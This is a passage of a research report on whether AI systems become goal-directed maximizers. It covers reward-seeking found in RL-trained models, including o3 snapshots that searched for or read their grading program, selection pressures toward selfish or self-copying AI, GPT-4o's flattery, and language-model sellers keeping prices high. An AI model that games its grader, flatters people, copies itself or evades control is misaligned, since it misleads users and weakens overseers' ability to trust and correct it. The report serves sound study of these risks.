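The method also detected reward-seeking in models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. The original gpt-oss-120b used a certain style of code 33 percentage points more often when it believed the grader preferred that style than when it believed the opposite. The difference was 86 points for the version trained to cheat. Training Kimi K2.5 to cheat raised its difference from 2 points to only 15, so such training doesn't make all models equally responsive to graders' preferences in general.

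These results are good evidence that RL can produce reward-seeking, but weaker evidence that it usually does. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after RL with automatically checked answers, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, including who trained them and on what tasks, so one failed replication can't show which difference matters. But it does suggest that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

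The experiments also can't show why a model seeks its grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim. The late snapshot's behavior fits the first row of the earlier table, but a model with a hidden aim could behave the same way whenever it believed a grader was watching.

### Why varied training might matter

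Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that training on more kinds of task makes one such trait, reward-seeking, more likely to emerge.

A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training has 20 rounds, and each round doubles the strength of every pattern that helps with that round's task. Reward-seeking helps with every task. Each habit helps with only one kind of task, but starts out 1,000 times as strong as reward-seeking.

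| Kinds of task | Rounds per kind | Growth of each habit | Growth of reward-seeking | Strength of reward-seeking compared with each habit at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576-fold | 1,048,576-fold | One thousandth |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024-fold | 1,048,576-fold | About equal |
| 4 | 5 | 32-fold | 1,048,576-fold | 33 times as strong |
| 20 | 1 | 2-fold | 1,048,576-fold | 524 times as strong |

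With one kind of task, the starting odds decide the outcome, but with 20 kinds, reward-seeking overcomes its disadvantage because every round trains it. The more careful toy model in *Physics of RL* similarly shows that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, however unlikely it is at the start. The variety required grows roughly as a power of how unlikely it was.

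The calculation generously assumes that practice in one kind of task strengthens reward-seeking equally in all the others. If a model learns to think about graders only when it writes code, "reward-seeking in code" is just another habit, and variety in the training tasks gives it no special advantage. o3's mixed results across coding tasks suggest that the transfer is incomplete. Reward-seeking also has to appear in some answers before training can reinforce it.

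Varied training also helps general strategies other than reward-seeking. A model can try to follow instructions in any task, so variety should strengthen that motive, provided that graders reward it. Reward-seeking has the advantage only in tasks where it conflicts with following instructions. The number of faulty tests may therefore matter as much as the number of different tasks.

### Consistent preferences

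Other research tests whether a finished model's choices fit a utility function. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, then looked for a set of utilities that would account for the answers. Larger and more capable models answered more consistently, and their preferences were less likely to form a cycle like the pizza eater's. Their choices between gambles also came closer to what expected utility theory requires.

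This is the most direct evidence that models become more coherent as they become more capable, and nobody trained them to maximize those utilities. But the models had to choose, so a model that couldn't compare two outcomes had no way to show it. The order of the options causes a related problem. Suppose a model always picks the first option. If researchers ask each question in both orders and average the results, each option wins half the time, and the model looks indifferent when it may only be responding to the order.

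A model's stated preferences can also differ from its conduct. It can rank outcomes consistently because it has learned how people usually rank them, without that ranking affecting the code it writes. It would count as a coherent maximizer only if its other choices fit the same utilities.

### Inconsistent mistakes

If capable models were coherent maximizers with the wrong goals, their mistakes should tend in the same direction each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues tested this by giving models the same tasks repeatedly and dividing their errors into two parts:

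average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that answers 104 every time has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is zero. A model that answers 96 half the time and 104 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 100 percent. The first model's errors could come from pursuing a wrong target, but the second model's errors average to zero, so they show no consistent direction toward any target.

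The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their mistakes became. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but they were often no more coherent on hard ones, and in some cases their errors were less systematic. They still made fewer mistakes overall, but as models grew, their systematic errors shrank faster than their random ones.

This counts against the idea that a model automatically comes to pursue one goal with determination as it becomes more capable. It is less reassuring about models that do have such a goal, because a hidden goal would have little effect on answers to ordinary test questions, and errors on those questions may come mainly from difficulty. Systematic errors don't prove that a model has a goal either, since a model that has learned a formula incorrectly will be wrong in the same direction every time.

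*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* are compatible because they measure different things. A person might rank 50 vacation destinations without contradiction and still make different mistakes planning a trip each year. Similarly, a model can state consistent preferences in one sentence but lose track of a task that takes hundreds of steps. Staying coherent over many steps matters more for whether it could carry out a long-term plan.

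### What a reward-seeker maximizes

Training has produced reward-seeking without anyone intending it, and whether a reward-seeking model is a coherent maximizer depends on what its utility function is allowed to refer to. If the function refers only to the expected score, the late o3 snapshot was fairly consistent, because it mostly kept its promise when it expected honesty to score well and mostly broke it otherwise. If the function has to refer to outcomes in the world, such as finished tasks or kept promises, the same model favored opposite outcomes under different graders.

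A reward-seeking model's apparent goals depend on who is grading it, much as the apparent goals of Ann and Ben's market depended on which of them was rich. Developers could therefore redirect the model by changing what it believes the grader rewards. But once it concludes that no grader is present, its interest in the score no longer guides its behavior, which will then depend on its other habits.

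A reward-seeker can also cause trouble while a grader is present, by trying to exploit the grader instead of doing the task. In tests designed to provoke reward-seeking, snapshots of o3 searched for the grading program or read it in up to a third of attempts. This requires some knowledge of how the grading works and a few steps of planning, which is part of the fourth sense of optimizing. It doesn't require a plan that extends beyond the task, and Højmark and colleagues' experiments provide no evidence of one.

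Training pushes a model to be coherent only where incoherence lowers its score. Suppose a model prefers speed to accuracy when it writes code, and accuracy to speed when it summarizes reports. If every task involves only one kind of work, this inconsistency doesn't lower the model's score, because the model never has to trade one kind off against the other. In a money pump, by contrast, the same agent faces all the trades in turn. A long project that combines both kinds of work would create such trades. The model might spend an hour to save a minute in one part and then waste that minute in another, and the grader would see only that the project was late. Longer and more connected tasks should therefore make coherence more valuable, at least within a single task.

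## Selection among AI systems in commercial use

Selection continues after training, as customers decide whether to pay for a model, rivals whether to imitate it, and its developer whether to build the next one the same way. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this process will tend to favor selfish systems and that humanity could lose control of its future as a result.

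### Selfishness without intent

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI systems. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. AI systems vary because companies adapt them to different jobs. They resemble their predecessors because developers reuse designs, data and training methods. Accurate, cheap or popular systems spread faster. According to Hendrycks, even if the systems in use changed beyond recognition within a year, each version would still resemble the one before it, so rapid turnover would only make evolution faster.

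Competition pressures companies and militaries to hand decisions over to AI systems, because those that refuse fall behind. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The two systems will usually act alike, but the second has more options and will do better whenever a hidden violation is profitable. If customers can't tell the difference, the second company will grow, and others will copy its methods.

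Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behavior that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by other males, which leads the mothers to mate again sooner, but no lion needs to know this. Similarly, a company can easily switch off an AI system that does one small job, but not one that its whole daily business depends on. The second system is more likely to stay in use, even if it never did anything to make itself indispensable.

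This kind of selfishness is much weaker than optimizing in the fourth sense, which requires a system to plan and resist interference. Hendrycks expects that capable systems will eventually be selfish on purpose too, but that is a further claim, because a trait can spread through its effects even if the system doesn't represent them.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but argue that the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In typical biological cases, variations are small and undirected, offspring inherit only from their parents, and nobody chooses who reproduces. AI developers make large, deliberate changes, borrow ideas from rivals, and decide which models to build and sell.

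The last difference matters most to Boudry and Friederich. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they satisfy Lewontin's conditions. Yet breeders have made many breeds gentle and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between a broad and a narrow meaning of natural selection. The broad meaning includes dog breeding, but they argue that only the narrow one, blind selection that nobody directs, reliably produces selfishness.

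Calling AI systems domesticated does not imply that they are safe. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. In a market, safety depends on what buyers, regulators and courts reward. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and accidents are expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

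Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aviation, because it has many more uses and developers don't fully understand how their models work. They reply that breeders also worked for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But failures can also be harder to detect in AI than in aviation, because plane crashes are public, while a customer may never learn that an AI system hid a mistake. Customers can't select against this behavior if they don't notice it, just as breeders can't select against aggression if they can't tell which dogs are aggressive.

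### Systems that copy themselves

Boudry and Friederich concede that they would expect AI systems to seek dominance and resist being switched off if the systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources over many generations. They call this going feral, after domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. They add that highly intelligent systems might instead design their own successors, and that this would not be blind selection either.

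In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which nobody does. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that developers will probably select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which may erode human control. They also argue that anyone can copy and modify an openly available model, so nobody controls the breeding.

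Maarten Boudry restated the case for domestication in May 2026, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* and at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He argues that selection by thousands of separate breeders is still domestication, and that their different tastes make it less likely that one type of AI will take over. Most crops and dog breeds also came from many separate breeders. He also points out that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control.

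The chess comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an AI agent may be able to run code or spend money. The point about many breeders is better, but it holds only if their tastes differ. If most platforms choose whichever model keeps people online longest, together they will favor that trait, even though none of them set out to change AI as a whole.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that developers can judge complicated systems only by their outward behavior, so tests may miss rare disasters. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in a million conversations. Ten thousand test conversations would have a 1 percent chance of revealing this, but a billion conversations with customers would produce about a thousand catastrophes. The paper also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions,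 or by exploiting security flaws. Müller and his coauthors say this makes an ecosystem scenario possible, though it isn't evolution yet.

Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides disagree mainly about how close the danger is and how bad it would be. Müller and his coauthors warn that any imperfect attempt to wipe out such agents would favor those that evade it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins permanently.

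### A demand for a model

In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks relied on verbal arguments even though biology and economics have many formal models of selection. Cowen wanted any such model to assume that people will, at least at first, copy and recommend the AI systems that please them. He also wanted it to assume that people can reward AI systems for results, as they do with employees and contractors, and stop investing in those that don't produce them.

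In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) built a model that includes something close to the first assumption, along with rewards for good behavior. In the model, each lineage of AI systems consists of many copies that share the same parameters and infrastructure. In every cycle of training and deployment, a copy either spends part of its resources helping people, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behavior, or spends all of them making more copies. Occasionally a shock, such as a flaw in the shared parameters, hits the whole lineage at once. People then restore some of the copies and may favor the helpful ones.

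Helping is a kind of insurance. A lineage that never helps grows faster in normal times, but if it depends entirely on people who restore only helpful copies, the first shock destroys it. Selection favors the mixture with the highest long-run growth, for the same reason that the Kelly rule puts some money on the less likely outcome. If people offer only restoration and no rewards in normal times, the share of helpful copies that selection favors is

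f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one. Here p is the chance of a shock, c is the share of resources that helping costs, and h is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. The accuracy s is the chance that people restore a helpful copy, and they restore an unhelpful one with a chance of 1 − s.

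The table applies the formula to a 2 percent chance of a shock and a cost of 10 percent.

| Accuracy of people's choices | Self-restoration relative to human restoration | Helpful share that selection favors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 95% | 0 | 15% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 21% | 0 |

So AI systems won't necessarily be helpful even if they depend completely on people and those people have perfect judgment. In this example, both conditions hold and only a fifth of the copies help. The result is the same if helping makes humanity richer and better able to support AI in general, because unhelpful lineages share that benefit without contributing to it.

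Rewards in normal times work much better. If people are 90 percent accurate, a reward worth 12.5 percent of a copy's normal resources makes up for what the copy loses by helping, and selection then favors lineages in which every copy helps. At 55 percent accuracy, the reward would have to be worth 100 percent. Cowen's optimism is therefore reasonable to the extent that people can tell which systems really help them.

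Even accurate judgment may not last, because it takes effort, and if everyone benefits from it equally, each person does better by leaving it to others. Lo and Zhao also find that when evaluation is imperfect, harsh penalties can favor systems that only appear aligned or that evade control. Their model includes human survival, but they assume that unhelpful copies harm people and helpful ones benefit them, so the model can't be used to estimate how large either effect would be.

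### A market of twenty agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested selection on language models. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

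One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, while the other did not fine mistakes but charged agents one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. In a third version, which had no payments, the experimenters removed two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
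|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random removal | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, even though nobody rewarded wrong answers, because models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps. An agent that wrote 310 tokens lost 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. By the end, successful prompts included instructions such as "Silence is mandatory." Rewording alone might make prompts more careful, so the version with random removal serves as a control. Accuracy rose there too, though not by a statistically significant amount, so selection may not explain the whole rise in the market with fines.

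No agent knew the payment rules, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds. As with Alchian's laundries, the population adapted although no member was trying to. This supports Hendrycks's claim that harmful traits can spread without intent. But the trait was carelessness, which is very different from a drive for power, and the experimenters chose a task in which they expected cheaper answers to be less accurate. Also, customers would have stopped paying for the answers if they had checked them.

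Agents can also drift toward bad behavior without population selection. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that competed and revised their own strategies in response to results became more deceptive, even where honest strategies could still succeed. This process is closer to individual firms learning by trial and error than to bankruptcy removing firms from a market.

### When AI systems design their successors

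*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors. People decide how much computing power each successor gets, and that amount is its fitness. Average fitness does not always rise. If every system designs only one successor, and each is worse than the last, average fitness falls because there are no better systems to select. Harris proves that fitness will approach the highest level the process can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of producing a copy that goes on copying itself.

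Selection may also favor deception. If people judge systems by the sum of their ability and an impression they can fake, the best scorer will be both able and deceptive. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgment. That should help against faked impressions, but models can also exploit faulty automatic tests, as reward-seeking models do in training.

### How closely commerce imitates optimization

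Selection acts like optimization only if the best variant exists, fitness matches the measure of interest, and the ranking of variants stays stable long enough for selection to act on it. For AI systems in commercial use, the question is whether selection will produce coherent maximizers with selfish goals.

Models have already shown some of the traits that worry people, such as flattering users, seeking reward and copying themselves. None of these is the same as pursuing one lasting aim across many tasks, and selection can't spread a trait that no system has. This limit can be easy to miss in simulations. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), for example, used replicator dynamics to study which of three types of agent would spread from equal starting shares, but this method can't produce a fourth type. Boudry and Friederich add that for selfishness to evolve by Darwinian selection,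 it would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

Commercial selection favors only some traits of a coherent maximizer. Customers with long projects will favor systems that stay consistent over hundreds of steps, but they have no reason to pay for a system that keeps pursuing its own goal after the project is over. Customers also don't always choose the system they like best. A company will keep its old model if a new one would save $30,000 a year but cost $100,000 to switch to and be out of date in two years. The old model then outlasts a better rival because it is already installed, much as a less efficient bakery can survive because it is next to the station, and this counts as selfishness in Hendrycks's sense even though it requires no goal.

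The ranking may not last long enough for weak advantages to matter. Suppose 1 percent of systems have a trait that makes them spread 10 percent faster per generation than the rest. They would need about 48 generations to become half of all systems. Lo and Zhao assume a generation takes three months to a year, so this would take 12 to 48 years, during which laws, prices and customers' tastes would probably change. A trait that doubled the rate of spread would need only seven generations, or about two to seven years. Prompts can change much faster than models, as Pilgrim and colleagues showed over 25 rounds. Commerce is therefore likely to select quickly for simple traits with large, immediate rewards, and only slowly, if at all, for a subtle long-term aim.

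Fast replacement also affects what can benefit from selection. When a developer retires a model after six months, no copies remain in use, but the developer may use the same methods to build its successors. Those methods can spread a trait even if no individual model lasts long enough to benefit from it.

### The users of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people excessively. By OpenAI's account, the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this reward helped weaken the signals that had limited flattery. Users in a small trial liked the new version, although some expert testers felt something was off. OpenAI released it anyway, then withdrew it within days when people complained.

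Users were selecting for answers that pleased them at the time, and their ratings affected both the training and the decision to release. This fits Cowen's prediction that AI systems will evolve to please people, but the prediction is less comforting than it sounds, because the same public that rewarded flattery in individual answers objected to it as a general habit. Boudry would call this domestication because people made every choice, even though they bred a trait they did not want.

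The GPT-4o case also counts against part of Boudry's later argument, in *What Does AI Want?*, that models don't really deceive, because a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. Flattery is not quite deception, and nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to secure its future. But users' reactions to its answers did affect the next version, which is the kind of feedback Boudry says is missing.

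When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. Users' attachment kept the model in service after its developer had decided to replace it, without any plan on the model's part. This resembles Hendrycks's example of a system that survives because switching it off is inconvenient. OpenAI later removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, in February 2026.

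We can't tell from this how strongly the market as a whole favors flattery. The people who protested may have been a small minority, and some of them may have missed the model's style or its usefulness for a particular job rather than its flattery. To measure the effect, we would need to know whether otherwise similar models gain customers when they flatter more.

### When a developer rejects its own model

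Developers can also select among models before customers do. Boudry says that AI companies respond to deceptive behavior by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. A company could go further and cancel a planned release if its tests showed that the new model deceived people more often than the old one and had trouble staying within the tasks they authorized.

Boudry and Friederich would expect this of a breeder with foresight. If the company did it while rivals were still selling their own models, it would also be evidence against the strongest version of Hendrycks's argument, that competition leaves companies unable to reject a capable but badly behaved system.

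A company that can afford to skip one release because a model failed its tests for bad behavior may not be able to skip five, and a rival with lower standards might sell a similar model. The public might hear about a model that failed, but not about one that passed when it shouldn't have. If the company later released a successor that passed, the test result alone wouldn't show whether the company had removed the bad behavior or selected a model whose bad behavior its tests don't detect.

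## Experiments with many AI agents under shared rules

Even if nobody replaced one AI system with another, the systems already in use could together produce results that none of them aims at. Gode and Sunder's auctions were efficient although no bidder was trying to make them so. Experiments can show whether shared rules also make a group of AI agents act as if it had an aim that no member has.

These experiments are imperfect tests of parts that optimize nothing, because researchers usually give language-model agents goals. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), for example, instructs each trader in a double auction to maximize its expected payoff, which makes the traders very different from random bidders. But each trader's goal concerns only its own payoff, so if a group of these agents reliably achieves something else, their goals can't fully explain it.

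### Sellers that keep prices high

Two competing sellers earn the most together if both charge a high price, but each can then gain by undercutting the other. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) simulates such a market, in which each unit costs its seller $1. The profits in the table follow from the paper's formula for demand.

| Prices | First seller's profit per period | Second seller's profit per period |
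|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 (the competitive price) | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| Both charge $1.92 (the best price for the pair) | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| First charges $1.66, second charges $1.92 | $41.17 | $20.08 |

Undercutting raises the first seller's profit by about $7 in the first period. If the second seller then cuts its price and both end up at $1.47, each earns over $11 less per period than before, so a seller that expects this response has a reason not to undercut.

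The market's design comes from a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello. Their sellers used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps an estimate of how much each price will earn, usually picks the price with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other did the same, and both then slowly returned to high prices. Critics doubted that this would happen in practice, because Q-learning needs long and costly training and rivals can easily exploit it.

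Language models don't need that training. Fish and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority but didn't mention collusion or that the rival was a program.

Prices rose well above the competitive level, and how far they rose depended on the wording of the instructions. One version included a warning not to undermine profitability, while another included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. Prices were higher with the first version, and the two sellers' combined profits came close to what a single company owning both would earn. GPT-5.2 also kept prices above the competitive level.

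To find out why, the researchers rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had without that sentence. So the pair acted as if it were maximizing joint profit, though neither agent had that aim. This depended on both the market's rules and the agents' ability to anticipate a price war.

### High prices without threats

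Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by punishing price cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high even if one seller never responds to the other.

Suppose two sellers have no costs, a customer will pay up to $100 each day, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. One seller picks a random price between zero and $100 every day and ignores everything the other does. The other learns from experience. If it charges p dollars, it makes the sale whenever the random price is higher, so

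average income = p × (100 − p) / 100.

At a price of $10, the random seller's competitor almost always makes the sale but earns only $9 a day on average. At $90, it also earns $9, because it rarely makes the sale. Its best price is $50, which earns $25. The random seller undercuts that price half the time and charges $25 on average when it does, so it earns $12.50 a day. The customer pays an average of $37.50, whereas ordinary competition would push the price close to zero.

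The random seller can do better with a different mix of prices. Suppose the chance that it charges more than p is 37/p for any p between $37 and $100, and it charges $100 on the remaining 37 percent of days. The learner earns about $37 a day at any price in that range; at $50, for example, it makes the sale 74 percent of the time. A tiny change to the mix can make a price just below $100 the learner's best choice. The random seller then undercuts it on 63 percent of days, at an average price of about $58, and also earns about $37 a day. The customer pays about $74 on average, which matches the researchers' numerical result of about 2/e, or 74 percent, of the monopoly price.

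The random seller has little to gain by responding to the learner, because the learner adapts to whatever it does. If the random seller cut its prices more often, the learner would eventually charge less too. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that with a suitable learning program, neither seller can gain more than a negligible amount by switching strategies.

The general theorem covers every "no-regret" learner, which in the long run earns about as much as it would have by always charging the best single price. If the other seller earns at least as much as it would by picking prices uniformly at random, the average price stays above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, though the proof guarantees only about 1 percent. The 74 percent figure comes from calculating the best mix of prices, which a careless seller might not find.

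Prices depend as much on the combination of sellers as on the rules. In theory, if both sellers use common no-regret programs, prices fall to the competitive level, although the proof allows an astronomically long time for this. Replacing the random seller with a second learner therefore removes the high prices, even though a learner pursues its own income better than a seller that picks prices uniformly at random.

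This example is closer than the language-model experiments to a system whose parts optimize nothing, because one of its two sellers has no aim. The other seller, the learner, has an aim, but it isn't to maximize the pair's joint profit. The pair can also recover from a disturbance, since the learner would eventually return to $50 if somebody erased its memory. A law that only banned threats between pricing programs would not prevent this outcome.

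### Language models in a double auction

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Vernon Smith's 1962 double auction with language models. The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with buyers' values and sellers' costs ranging from $0.75 to $3.25. The equilibrium was six trades at $2. Each round lasted up to 300 turns, and in each turn a randomly chosen agent could make an offer. The researchers instructed the agents to maximize their profit.

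The table shows averages over ten runs of five rounds each. Price scatter is the typical distance of prices from $2, as a percentage of $2. The figures for people come from Smith's experiment.

| Traders | Efficiency, first round | Efficiency, last round | Price scatter, first round | Price scatter, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 20.1 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 24.7 | 28.1 |
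| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 27.6 | 11.7 |
| People | not reported | not reported | 11.8 | 3.5 |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest model, converged fairly steadily, as people do, and even its final prices were about three times as scattered as people's. GPT-5.4 did worst on efficiency. In its fourth round, the traders gained 36 percent of the possible gains, or about $2.70 out of $7.50.

The main cause was haggling. Most offers improved on the previous one by a single cent, and GPT-5.4's traders rarely traded until the best bid and best ask had almost met. If the best bid is $1 and the best ask is $3, closing the gap one cent at a time takes 200 of the 300 turns. GPT-5.4 mini's buyers often raised the bid by more than 25 cents, so their market had more trades in the same time.

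Random no-loss traders, whose markets can be about as efficient as people's, avoid this problem because their next offer may jump across the whole gap. The comparison isn't exact, since Struski and colleagues didn't run random traders under their own rules, and a longer round might have allowed more trades. Still, the results suggest that good auction rules, which can make up for traders who don't look for a better deal, may not make up for traders who hold out too long for one.

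The experiment also complicates research on collusion, because language models may not reach the competitive price even when they aren't colluding. GPT-5.4 mini's average price was above $2 in every round, but its sellers weren't necessarily colluding. Fish and colleagues have stronger evidence than a high price alone, because they changed what an agent had written about price wars and its prices changed.

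### A marketplace that favors the first offer

Unlike in a double auction, where offers are compared by rule, buyers in many online markets have to compare offers themselves. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulation of such a market at Microsoft. Assistant agents searched for restaurants or contractors on behalf of customers, questioned the agents of those businesses, and paid for an order. The researchers told the assistants to maximize their customers' utility.

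A customer might want flautas and outdoor seating. If the meal's average price is $11, an order that meets both requirements is worth twice that in the simulation, $22. Paying $10 for such an order leaves the customer $12 better off, while paying $8 at a restaurant without outdoor seating leaves them $8 worse off. Always choosing the cheapest menu with flautas is a poor strategy because it ignores the seating.

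With an ordinary search tool, the leading commercial models of the time did better than both that strategy and a random choice among restaurants with the right menu. When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Longer lists reduced customers' total benefit. In one restaurant market, it fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 when the search returned 100 results instead of three.

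The assistants also chose the business that made the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time, and hardly ever chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If businesses learned this, they would have more reason to invest in fast replies than in better food or lower prices, and the market as a whole would seem to optimize for speed, which no customer had asked for. This is a prediction, because the businesses in the experiment did not learn from earlier sales. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites later work in which platforms and sellers did learn, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of shopping agents at consumers' expense.

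The leading models showed little preference for the first business in a list of search results, so the problem seems to be the order in which proposals arrive. It might help to change the rules so that the marketplace holds all proposals until a deadline and then shows them together. In Sunder's models, too, an auction is more efficient if it collects many bids before matching them.

### Measuring whether a group is more than its members

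Efficiency and prices measure only what a group achieves. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used a guessing game to try to measure how far a group's members work together. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each named a whole number, and the total had to match a hidden target. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't know one another's guesses or how many agents were playing.

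Suppose ten agents' guesses have to add up to 203. If they all guess the same number, the total can be 200 or 210, but never 203. Some have to guess higher than others, although nobody assigns these roles.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several parts provide together but not separately. Imagine a lamp that lights up only when two coins show different sides. One coin reveals nothing about the lamp, but both together reveal everything. One of Riedl's tests applies this idea to the group:

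score = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

V is the group's total error, and Xₖ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A positive score means the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the agents' guesses do when the information from each guess is measured separately and added up.

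Two hundred groups played each of three versions of the game. One version gave only the rules, one also gave each agent a personality, and one added an instruction to think about what the others might do. Synergy was statistically significant in all three versions when the groups were pooled, and corrected estimates were also above zero. But only about 3.5 percent of individual groups passed the usual significance test for the score above, fewer than the 5 percent that would pass by chance, so the result is less solid than the pooled test suggests.

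The instruction to think about others had a clearer effect. The current guesses of three agents reliably predicted the group's later error only when agents received this instruction, and more of these groups developed stable differences between members. But the three guesses together predicted little more than the best pair of them did, and these groups weren't significantly more likely to find the target.

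A group can therefore be more than its members in this statistical sense without performing better. The group also did not acquire a new aim, because Riedl had told every agent to help reach the target. The differences between versions came from changes to the agents' instructions, not to the rules of the game.

### Processes that carry on whoever takes part

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

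Critch's main worry is competition to produce more. In one scenario, companies that use AI to automate management pull ahead of those that don't. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they no longer need human workers or customers and use up resources that people need to live. In other versions, engineering is automated first, or banks automate instead of losing their business to digital currencies. Countries with strict rules loosen them or lose economic influence. Every version ends the same way, so making one company's AI safe, or shutting it down, might only let another take its place.

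Critch does not call these processes agents, and suggests looking instead for the feedback that keeps them going. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says that a market's structure and the roles within it explain such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms. In this report's terms, the claim is that a system can recover from disturbances without planning.

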